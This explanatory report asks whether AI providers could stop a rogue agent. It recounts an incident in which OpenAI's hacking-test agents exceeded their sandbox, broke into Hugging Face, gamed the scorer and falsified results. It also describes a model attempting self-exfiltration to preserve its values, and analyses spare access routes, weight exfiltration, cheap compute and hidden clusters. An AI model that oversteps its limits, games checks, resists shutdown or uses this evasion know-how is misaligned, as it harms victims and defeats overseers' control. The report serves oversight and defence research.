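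Other people buy access in bulk. The campaigns that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax and two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and produced over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the developers went through commercial resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

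Those figures call for some caution because they come from a company that is accusing its competitors and uses the case to argue for export controls. The claim that account bans are weak is easier to accept, because Google describes the same problem. Its researchers observed groups linked to China using, or trying to use, software that registers accounts automatically or pools many accounts. Anthropic has responded by looking for shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, where fraud was most common, so honest students and researchers now face tighter checks too.

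People with money and some experience of fraud were behind all these operations. A rogue agent would have to find new access by itself, and the evidence about that is only anecdotal. API Evangelist (2026) relays an account of an experiment at the music service SoundCloud, where engineers asked an agent to build an app but had no API key to give it. The agent took an access token from SoundCloud's website and rewrote the app to use the company's internal API, which nobody had suggested. The token gave access to SoundCloud's data, not to a language model, but an agent that needed a model could do something similar with a key it found.

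Robin Sloan (2026), in *Rifling the drawers*, relays a complaint from someone who spent a day testing a scaffold called prime-agent. It found the user's keys for OpenAI and OpenRouter, a reseller of many companies' models, and began using them instead of the subscriptions the user had intended. The user couldn't find a proper way to disable this and asked for a kill switch. This is one person's report, and it sounds more like a badly designed convenience than a model's attempt to get around a restriction, since no provider had cut the agent off. Still, a scaffold that searches for keys by default would do the same after a provider revoked its access.

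Many exposed API keys can be found online. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, explains that a Google Maps key, which developers are supposed to publish on their websites, can start to work for Gemini if its owner later enables Gemini in the same project. The security company Truffle Security found 2,863 exposed Google keys in a single public copy of the web. But many leaked keys no longer work. In *Leaked key sociology*, Anand describes a search through students' public code that quickly turned up Gemini keys, but Google's servers refused most of the ones Anand tried.

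### How spare routes add up

A simple calculation shows how much spare routes help an agent. Suppose each agent has *m* routes to a model, and the providers close any given route with probability *q*. If the closures are independent of one another, the providers close all of an agent's routes with probability *q*<sup>*m*</sup>. The share of agents still running is then

1 − *q*<sup>*m*</sup>

If 1,000 agents each have one route and providers close 95% of routes, 50 agents will still be running on average. With two routes each, about 98 will still be running, and with three, about 143. To get back down to 50 when each agent has three routes, providers would have to close 98.3% of routes.

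The formula assumes that closures are independent, which is doubtful. For PROMPTSTEAL's 284 keys, it gives a chance of about one in two million that all of them get closed. But SentinelLABS traced the keys to a leaked collection, and if Hugging Face had gone through that collection, it could have revoked them together. A ban at one company also makes a ban at the next more likely, because Anthropic shares technical signs of fraud with other AI developers and cloud providers. If each agent's three routes always closed together, 50 agents would be left, the same as with one route.

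Closing one route can also make others harder to close, for example if an operator who loses one key hides the rest better. But if providers still close 95% of each kind of route, each kind leaves an average of 50 agents with a working connection, so three kinds leave an average of at most 150. The figure of 143 is therefore close to the worst case, and the true number could be much lower.

The choice of *q* and *m* matters more. For an open-weight model on the agent's own machine, *q* is zero, so every agent with such a model keeps running. Some people expect local models to make the off-switch useless for this reason. The formula also describes only a single moment. An agent that can open new accounts gains routes after the cut, and a surviving agent with a spare key could restart copies whose scaffolds are still on their machines.

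If the 1,000 agents are copies of one another, they will probably look alike to the provider, which may then recognise all of them or none. An average of fifty agents left running could therefore mean a 95% chance that every copy stops and a 5% chance that all 1,000 keep running.

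## Detecting and identifying a rogue agent in time

A provider can stop an agent by refusing its requests only while the agent still needs to send them. For the off-switch to work against an agent that is trying to become independent, this condition has to hold:

time to detect + time to identify + time to decide + time to cut < time to independence

Both sides start when the agent first acts outside its operator's control. Detection ends when somebody who can raise the alarm learns that something is wrong, so a record that nobody reads doesn't count. Identification means finding out which company serves the agent's model and which account or internal project sends the requests. People with the authority to stop the agent then have to decide to do it, even though the evidence may be weak and a mistake would do some harm. Cutting lasts until the provider refuses every request from the agent,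 including those sent with spare keys. The agent reaches independence when it has a route to a model that the provider can't close, such as a copy of the weights on someone else's hardware. If it had an open-weight model as a fallback from the start, the right-hand side is zero and no provider can act fast enough.

A provider can sometimes save time on identifying the rogue agent by turning off the whole service, but that decision is harder and takes longer to make. When many agents work together, the provider has to stop all of them before any one becomes independent, since an agent with its own model could run it for the others.

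The second deadline, which usually comes earlier, is to cut access before the agent does serious damage. An agent can do this damage while it still depends entirely on its provider, so cutting access in time to keep it from becoming independent may still be too late for its victims.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 offers the best-documented measurements of the delays on the left-hand side.

### A hacking test that reached the internet

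OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent received software with a specified vulnerability and had to exploit that vulnerability to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it ran the tests without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests from customers, so that it could measure the models' full abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes (closed environments) without direct access to the internet, but they could install software through Artifactory, a program that stores software packages on OpenAI's own network.

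In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Most or all of the others used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

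Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In OpenAI's attempts, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents that couldn't succeed in the intended way looked for ways to cheat, and Artifactory was one of the few systems they could reach.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before July. By 26 May, agents in training had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents, as well as forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report doesn't describe any response.

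On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

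By then OpenAI had detected the activity and identified its source, so the failure was in the decision. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to hack, so the responders may have seen the scanning as an untidy side effect of a legitimate experiment. They would probably have been more worried if the same alert had been about an unknown program on the network.

The agents kept their administrator rights for another week. Late on 4 July their activity overloaded Artifactory and took it down. When responders investigated on 5 July, they found an administrator-level compromise, took the program offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the next day they had set up a fresh copy and blocked the routes that the agents had used. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed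 on 7 July.

The revoked credentials were logins to Artifactory, so revoking them didn't cut off access to the models. New agents could still look for another way through Artifactory, and some had useful experience. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI began training the persistent model on 11 June, while messages from earlier agents were still in Artifactory. Deleting those messages in July couldn't remove anything the model had already learned from them.

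### The attack on Hugging Face

An agent reached a public website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined had started only about three hours before. Later that day, agents found a new way to leave one another messages in Artifactory.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets.

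Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the tests were scored. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of each run and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified vulnerability. They hoped to find earlier test runs or other clues about the scorer on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

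On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face logins that people had exposed online, and posted them to the board. At 04:38 the next morning, agents got one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal information, including more credentials. By that afternoon they could run their own commands on it. In under 13 hours they went from a single process on one server to administrator access on several groups of machines. They copied private data and four private collections of source code.

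At about 01:30 on 12 July, most of the agents in the attack stopped simultaneously, including all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process killed the runs, because the agents hadn't discussed running out of their allotted budget at the same time. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so its responders can't have ended it on purpose.

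### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the breach was revealed by a combination of signals from a detection system that uses language models to sort through security records. The company then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what had happened. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that it used a Chinese open-weight model for this. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July.

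Hugging Face still didn't know whose agents had attacked it. The attack had run through many short-lived sandboxes and used public services to pass on commands. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company hadn't determined which model was behind the agents, or whether it was hosted or open-weight. Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems, but it couldn't ask a provider to cut them off, because it didn't know which provider to ask or whether there was one.

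OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity connected with Artifactory. Agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The responders traced this to ExploitGym but had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face.

A routine request revealed the connection on 20 July. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory system.

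Each company had evidence that the other lacked. Hugging Face had traces of the break-in, including an address that belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI had records of the agents' reasoning, in which many of them wrote openly that they were attacking Hugging Face. The two companies quickly connected the cases once they compared their evidence, but this was a week after the attack had ended. A standing arrangement for victims and AI companies to exchange such traces could have saved several days.

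Identification could take longer if the agents belonged to a customer. The victim's logs would show the address of the customer's computer or a rented server, so the provider would have to search the traffic of all its customers for signs of the attack. But every decision the agents made would have passed through the provider's servers as text, and if the provider kept the text, it could search it for the victim's name.

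### How long each step took

The table gives the main delays, based on the times in OpenAI's report and, for the lockout, on Wijk and colleagues.

| What happened | Start | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet; OpenAI's tool raises an alert | 8 July, 00:06 | 19 July, 12:03 | 11 days 12 hours |
| Hugging Face's server discloses internal data; Hugging Face locks the agents out | 11 July, 04:38 | 13 July | About 2 days |
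| Hugging Face's server discloses internal data; OpenAI links the attack to its own agents | 11 July, 04:38 | 20 July | About 9 days |
| OpenAI's tool raises an alert; responders start to stop the runs | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI's tool raises an alert; OpenAI shuts down the last related model version | 19 July | 29 July | About 10 days |

Detection accounts for about 98% of the time between internet access and the first attempts to stop the runs, though that figure depends on where the count starts. The July alert came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access in May. But by 27 June, OpenAI already had an alert and had traced it to the right evaluation, and the shutdown did not begin until 19 July, 22 days later. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

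Hugging Face detected the agents and locked them out in about two days. Its task was easier than OpenAI's in one respect, because nobody has a legitimate reason to hack into Hugging Face's servers, while OpenAI had asked its agents to hack. A provider faces a problem similar to OpenAI's when security companies pay for its models to test their clients' defences, because their requests can look very much like an attacker's.

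OpenAI responded within hours of the alert on 19 July, but in the five and a half hours before responders began to stop the runs, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a store in OpenAI's cloud systems. They also took full control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. One agent completed its assigned hacking task at 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began.

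OpenAI owned the machines and had the weights, but it needed ten days to find every running version from the research model's family. It had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported on 23 July that all work with the family had ended. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model itself. Four days later it shut down one more version from the same family, which had seen little use. OpenAI doesn't report that this version took part in the attack.

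Those ten days would matter if even one surviving agent could restart the others. An outside provider could probably refuse requests for a model version faster, because all its customers reach the model through the same interface, while research groups inside a company may run their own copies in many places.

### What the incident can't measure

The agents ran on OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI didn't have to find a customer's account before it could stop them. The incident is therefore evidence of how well a developer watches its own experiments, and only indirect evidence of how quickly a provider would notice a customer's rogue agent.

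OpenAI had also turned off safeguards that it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the model's tendency to break into systems outside its task fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the scaffold and instructions that customers use. A separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI ran these tests itself and designed them after it knew what to look for, but they suggest that an ordinary customer's agent would have been less likely to start such an attack and that OpenAI would have been more likely to notice it.

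Nothing found so far shows that the agents wanted to become independent of OpenAI. They wanted a passing score, which only OpenAI's tests could give them, so this case provides no measured value for the right-hand side of the condition. Under the same monitoring, an agent that did want independence would have had 11 and a half days on the internet before the alert. It might also have been more careful and taken longer to notice. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in this case often thought about getting past automated checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people.

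The agents didn't help detect the attack either. Many recognised that it was outside their task, and a few limited what they did for ethical reasons. But in about 1,300 records of individual runs, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered reporting the attack, and none in which it tried. Some agents remarked that they had no way to report it, but they didn't look for one. A simple reporting channel, with training to use it, might be an easy way to speed up detection, although an agent that had joined the attack could presumably misuse the channel.

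The records are not entirely reliable. Some agents developed a way to disguise which command they had run, in order to fool the scorer. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. However, Wijk and colleagues found falsified results in at least 96, or about 7%, of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two accounts may refer to different logs. All the cases found were small, obvious tests with preparations visible in the transcripts, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones.

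Their investigation had other limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, and their questions covered only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Almost all of the records they read date from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they write that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, which they needed because most of the transcripts were far too long for people to read.

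AI agents did much of the reading, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught several mistakes and expect there are more. They noticed no deliberate deception, but they aren't confident they would have noticed it.

The investigation didn't cover OpenAI's detection and response, so the dates of the alerts and the decisions that followed come from OpenAI alone. The number of agents and the course of the attack have some independent support. Willison's timeline doesn't add a second source for the dates and decisions, because he compiled it mainly from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

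### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI has since changed what its responders should do when they are unsure. It is also expanding a system in which AI monitors review agents' written reasoning and actions. Before the incident, this monitoring focused on programming agents that OpenAI's staff used and covered research and testing much less.

The system works roughly as follows.

1. When a monitor finds something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
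2. The most severe alerts, such as one about an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page a responder at any hour. That person can end the experiment.
3. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page within a short time.

The third step makes pausing the default. On 27 June the evaluation continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule it would have had to pause unless they could show that nothing was wrong, which they couldn't have done, because the agents were using Artifactory to get into other parts of the network. This assumes that OpenAI would have treated the alert as severe enough for the rule to apply. The alert came from a network monitoring tool, not from the system that reads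 the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI is still writing the criteria for which kinds of behaviour staff have to escalate.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The breach began about 76 hours after the agents reached the internet, so the page would have come within roughly the first 52 hours. On 19 July, responders began stopping runs within six hours of the alert, so an equally quick response to the earlier page could have prevented the attack.

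This claim is plausible for these agents because they reasoned in readable English, often described what they were doing, and made little effort to disguise it. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident, so good results on the same incident are weak evidence about the next one. No outside group has confirmed the claim. Even if true, it would also be weak evidence about a model like the fictional Sable, whose reasoning people can't read.

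False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a monitor watches 20,000 runs and wrongly raises a severe alert for one in a thousand. The responders would get 20 false alarms, and each would pause an experiment unless they ruled it out within half an hour. OpenAI hasn't published an error rate, so the true number could be much lower or higher. If it is high, staff will be under pressure to make the monitor less sensitive or to dismiss alerts too easily, and they could again mistake a real attack for an ordinary side effect of a test.

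## Copying out the weights and finding computers to run them

An agent could become independent of its provider by copying the provider's model to a machine outside the provider's control. It would be just as capable, because it would still be using the same model, and its requests would no longer go through the provider's filters and monitors. The copy would fall behind as the provider trained better models, but it could stay dangerous for a long time.

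A rogue agent that takes this route needs both a copy of its weights and hardware that can run them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how AI companies could protect their models from thieves, notes that someone with stolen weights would still need compute for inference and the model's architecture, the structure it had before training. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Neither costs much compared with training. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

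### How long the file takes to leave

Companies don't publish the sizes of their closed frontier models. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that the top open-weight models are about one terabyte (TB), which can serve as a stand-in, though closed models may be several times larger. RAND cites a 2023 estimate that GPT-4's weights already took up terabytes.

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a connection that carries a billion bits a second (1 Gbit/s) takes 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours, to transfer it. The table gives the times for other speeds and for a larger file.

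| Size of file | 10 Gbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 9.3 days |
| 5 TB | 1.1 hours | 11 hours | 4.6 days | 46 days |

A developer can therefore gain days or weeks by limiting how fast data can leave its systems, but the delay only helps if it notices the problem in that time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had been on the internet for 11 and a half days before the company's monitoring tool raised an alert. A 1 TB file takes about nine days to send over a 10 Mbit/s connection, so it could have left before the alert. A limit of about 8 Mbit/s would have made the transfer last until then. OpenAI would probably notice a large outgoing transfer sooner than it noticed hacking by agents it had told to hack.

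Strict limits on outgoing data are more practical than they may sound, because models answer in text, which takes up little space. A token is roughly four bytes, so a 10 Mbit/s connection could carry about 300,000 tokens a second, excluding the formatting around them. A large provider sends out much more than that in total, so it would have to set a limit for each group of machines as well as for the whole company. RAND makes a similar point about size, which it expects to make theft easier to monitor or prevent. It also notes that customers expect the API to be online all the time, so the company can't simply disconnect the machines that hold the weights.

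Limits are harder to apply in research. Developers usually train a frontier model on many machines, each with its own copy of the weights, and save many intermediate versions. Staff may have good reasons to move those files between buildings, and an unauthorised copy would look much like the authorised ones. The times in the table assume the file is not compressed. Compression would shorten the transfer but might reduce the model's quality. A thief with physical access would not need the network, since 1 TB fits on an ordinary portable drive.

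### Theft by people and exfiltration by a model

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and its developer couldn't get it back. It cites a Meta language model that leaked online in March 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

RAND based its advice largely on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, RAND's study identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. The study also estimates which of them are feasible for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded governments, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. According to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety group FAR.AI,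 a company at SL1 can defend itself against amateurs, one at SL3 against cybercrime groups and insiders, and one at SL5 against a government that has made it a priority target.

AI companies still seem to be well short of the highest security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is only a first revision of the requirements for it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national effort to reach it. According to the FAR.AI talk, some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops. A limit on traffic leaving the data centre doesn't protect those copies, although the speaker expected companies to confine weights to data centres.

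One of RAND's main suggestions is to let staff use the weights without being able to copy them. Most people who work with a model need to run or test it, and few need to read the whole file. A company can give them an interface that only lets them run and test the model, and then concentrate on securing that interface. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) also recommends this approach, with the aim of limiting the number of people who can get at the weights without anyone else's approval.

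Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind tests each model for dangerous capabilities and adds security if it finds them. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published similar frameworks by the end of 2023. This approach avoids heavy security for harmless models, but it depends on tests detecting a dangerous capability before someone steals the weights.

Shah and colleagues treat theft by a person as misuse and exfiltration by the model as misalignment, meaning that the AI knowingly causes harm its developer didn't intend. The two can overlap if a misaligned model recruits a malicious person to help it get out. Some defences, such as a tight limit on outgoing data, work against both. But a model that does research for its developer doesn't have to break in as an outside attacker does, and it may have legitimate access to many systems. Shah and colleagues therefore propose treating the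 AI as an untrusted insider, an idea from computer security, with restricted permissions and constant monitoring. This becomes harder if the company relies on the model for security, as OpenBrain does with Agent-4 in *AI 2027*.

Nobody has publicly reported a model copying its own weights out of a developer's systems on its own initiative. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, covers models released up to October 2025 and found no evidence that they try to replicate spontaneously. But the institute's announcement of *RepliBench* (2025), a set of replication tests, cites experiments in which models tried to exfiltrate themselves. In Anthropic's experiment, training rewarded a model for behaviour that conflicted with its existing values, and the model tried to copy its weights out to preserve those values. The institute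 concluded that the main barrier to this outside the laboratory might be lack of ability rather than lack of motive.

That conclusion is plausible but rests on situations that researchers designed to give the model a reason to leave. Most agents probably never have such a reason. But in the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control over parts of the company's infrastructure to get a better test score. An agent could get close to the weights in the same way, without looking for them.

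A rogue agent or a competitor could also try to imitate a model without copying its weights, by collecting its answers through the API and training another model on them. Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of doing this. The result is an approximation whose quality depends on the number of answers and on the model trained on them. This method requires compute for training as well as inference, so it would be a slow way to escape for an agent whose access might end at any moment.

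### What it costs to run the copy

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in GPU memory. A standard server with eight 141-gigabyte (GB) GPUs has 1,128 GB of GPU memory. A 1 TB model fits, with 128 GB left over for the text it is processing.

Rental prices change often and differ between companies. At an assumed $3 an hour for each GPU, the server would cost $24 an hour, or $17,280 for 30 days. A 5 TB model would need five such servers, which would cost $86,400 for 30 days. Even at twice the assumed price, a small business or a moderately successful fraudster could afford either setup.

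One server can probably run a few dozen agents. At RAND's estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, $24 pays for 4.8 million tokens, or about 1,300 a second over an hour. That is enough for about 26 agents, each using 50 tokens a second continuously. This is a rough guide, since RAND's figure dates from 2024 and was an upper limit.

A few dozen agents could do a lot of harm, but they couldn't keep up with the company that trained them. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, although it then runs on only a few. Even the 2,000 GPUs that the fictional Sable acquires would cost $4.3 million for 30 days at the same assumed price. Needing far more hardware for training than for running makes it harder for an agent to build a successor, but the agent is also harder to find because it can keep running on so little.

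### Tests of whether a model could do this alone

The UK AI Security Institute designed RepliBench to find out how much of this a model could manage without human help. It worked backwards from successful replication and arrived at four abilities that an agent would need:

- obtaining the weights from a controlled environment
- obtaining money or compute
- setting itself up on new machines
- keeping its access to those machines and avoiding human control

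RepliBench has 20 evaluations, each made up of several tasks. The announcement gives the total as 65 in the text and 86 in a caption. In one evaluation, the agent has to copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength. In another, it has to set up a working copy of itself, with a model to run it, and the copy then has to do the same on the next machine. The institute ran the evaluations in closed environments and simulated cloud and payment companies where possible.

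The institute tested seven models in the first round, and none had all the necessary abilities. The best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 when it faced only the hardest versions. Each score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeded in only 7% of its attempts would score about 52%. This is a fair measure for some steps, such as filling in an order form, which an agent can try ten times. But ten attempts to get past the protection around the weights would probably set off an alarm.

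Models did well with clear interfaces, such as cloud companies' websites, and with cryptocurrency transactions. They struggled to get past realistic security around the weights and to build a copy that would keep running reliably. They failed completely at a simple identity check that required a photograph of a face and a matching identity document. The institute expected models to do better on this check soon, because better image generators came out just after the test.

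The UK AI Security Institute reports that on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and that two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The leading models were still best at the early stages (obtaining compute and money) and weakest at setting themselves up on new machines and staying there.

The tests are simplified and measure each ability separately, while a real agent would have to do everything in order without anyone noticing, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that an agent would escape six times out of ten. With an independent 60% chance at each of four stages, it would get through all four only 13% of the time. The institute warns in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate, or that it would try to.

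Failure is more informative, because a model that can't do the individual tasks is unlikely to manage the whole sequence. But the scores may be too low, because some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to go on, and others stopped early or claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't started. The newest results are also more than a year old, and models have become considerably more capable since. The tests also assume that the agent works alone, but a person could steal the weights or rent the server, which would let the agent skip the stage it finds hardest.

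### Cloud companies and payment firms

Who could stop a stolen copy, and how they might notice it, depends on how the agent obtained its computers.

| Where the copy runs | Who could stop it | What might draw their attention |
|---|---|---|
| A rented server | The cloud company; the bank or card company that handles the payments | False documents, unpaid bills, complaints from victims |
| Capacity stolen from another customer | The customer or the cloud company | An unexpected bill of about $576 a day |
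| Purchased hardware in a private building | The landlord, the electricity company or the police | Unusual deliveries, or about 10 kilowatts of constant power use |

Once the cloud company knows what it is hosting, it can turn off the machine without anyone's cooperation. But it is much less likely than the provider to realise that something is wrong, because it usually sees only that a customer's GPUs are busy, and it has promised customers not to inspect what they run. The developer could warn cloud companies and help them recognise the stolen file, but it would first have to discover the theft.

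Payment firms have more practice in checking customers, since banks already have to verify customers' identities under "know your customer" (KYC) rules. The models completely failed RepliBench's identity check, which suggests that such rules were a real obstacle in early 2025. But an agent that can handle cryptocurrency, as these models could, can avoid banks if it finds one cloud company that accepts cryptocurrency and doesn't ask for documents.

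Some proposals would extend know-your-customer (KYC) rules to cloud companies, so that anyone who rents powerful GPUs has to prove their identity. A rule meant to catch the training of a dangerous model could exempt everyone who rents fewer than a thousand GPUs and miss very little, but one meant to catch a stolen copy would have to cover a single server with eight GPUs, which is an ordinary order for a start-up or a university group. Checking all of these customers would be expensive and would annoy many honest ones. The rule would also have to apply almost everywhere, because the agent could rent from whichever company, in whichever country, had the weakest checks.

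Even a careful KYC check confirms only that a customer exists. It wouldn't reveal that an agent was paying the customer to rent the server, or that an agent had taken over the account of a customer who passed the check years ago. Cloud companies could catch some of these cases by watching for sudden changes in how an account is used, as card companies do. The check would still help after an attack by giving investigators a name to start from.

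Barnett wants governments to find out where existing AI chips are and to require new ones to report their location securely in order to work. He also suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from large cloud companies instead. An agent would then have fewer privately owned servers to use, and more of the remaining ones would be in places where somebody could turn them off. Barnett's main aim is to preserve governments' ability to restrict the training of dangerous models. A stolen copy on eight GPUs is a side issue for him, and he considers restrictions on running models much harder to enforce than restrictions on training them.

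### Finding and closing hidden clusters

Suppose a stolen copy has earned some money and spread to small clusters of one or two servers each. Could governments and companies find them all?

Authorities could probably at least keep the number of copies small. The agent has to earn enough money to rent its clusters, and committing crimes on a large scale attracts investigators. The more copies it runs, the more traces it leaves. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, whose owners would cooperate with a serious search. The copies would also have far less compute than the leading AI companies, which could use better models to find them.

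Keeping the number of rogue clusters small is easier than getting it to zero. GPUs that can run a model are spread across many countries, and a server that uses as much power as a few electric ovens doesn't stand out. Police have tried for decades to eliminate hacker groups and insurgencies organised as separate cells, with mixed success. If each cluster had its own accounts and its own way of earning money, finding one wouldn't lead investigators to the next. None of this requires superhuman ability, so it could apply to models far from capable of taking over the world.

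A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Say that each cluster costs $17,280 a month and that investigators close a share *c* of the clusters every month, along with whatever money those clusters have earned. To keep the total number steady, each surviving cluster has to have earned

$17,280 / (1 − *c*)

If investigators close 10% a month, that comes to $19,200. At 50% it is $34,560, and at 90% it is $172,800. With about 26 agents to a cluster, each agent would have to bring in roughly $1,300 a month at the 50% rate and $6,600 at the 90% rate. Earning $1,300 looks achievable for an agent that can do paid programming work or commit fraud. Earning $6,600 would be difficult for an agent that also had to hide.

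The number of clusters grows if agents earn more than this, and eventually falls to zero if they earn less. So investigators don't have to find every cluster at once, as long as they close clusters faster than the agents can pay for new ones. Closures may not be independent here either, since one shared mistake could expose the whole network. But if even one country refused to cooperate, clusters could survive there indefinitely.

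Barnett is on the pessimistic side. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, and thinks a catastrophically dangerous model that can replicate could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down after release. He classes such a release as almost impossible to reverse. He also accepts that some models might spread widely but be far from capable of large-scale harm. A few surviving clusters running such models would be a permanent nuisance, like spam or computer viruses. The two sides may disagree less than it seems, because someone can believe both that a few clusters would survive and that they wouldn't matter much.

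Rogue copies would matter more if governments decided to slow down AI development. Copies with little compute can't catch up with companies that are advancing quickly, but they might if those companies stopped. Governments that could agree on a slowdown could presumably also agree to hunt for rogue copies. But hidden copies would be harder to find than AI companies, which have offices, employees and large electricity bills.

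For the most extreme case, Barnett relies on a RAND paper about measures of last resort, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). Vermeer imagines an AI that has spread around the world, can survive without human maintainers and poses an imminent threat to humanity. He considers three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

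The first is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive a pulse that disabled the power grid. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate.

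Shutting down the internet would do less direct damage, but it may not be possible. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the root servers, the top level of the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, have their headquarters in US territory. If all 12 stopped, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, when stored copies of the records expired, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. The physical network has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, too many to disconnect. Even a complete shutdown would only stop the AI from spreading and coordinating. It wouldn't remove the AI, because a server with a copy of the weights can run the model offline.

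Vermeer's remaining option is to release software that would either use up the computing capacity the rogue AI needs or delete the AI wherever it has spread. Nobody has built such a tool for this purpose, and the tool itself could get out of control. He concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and put most of their effort into preventing one.

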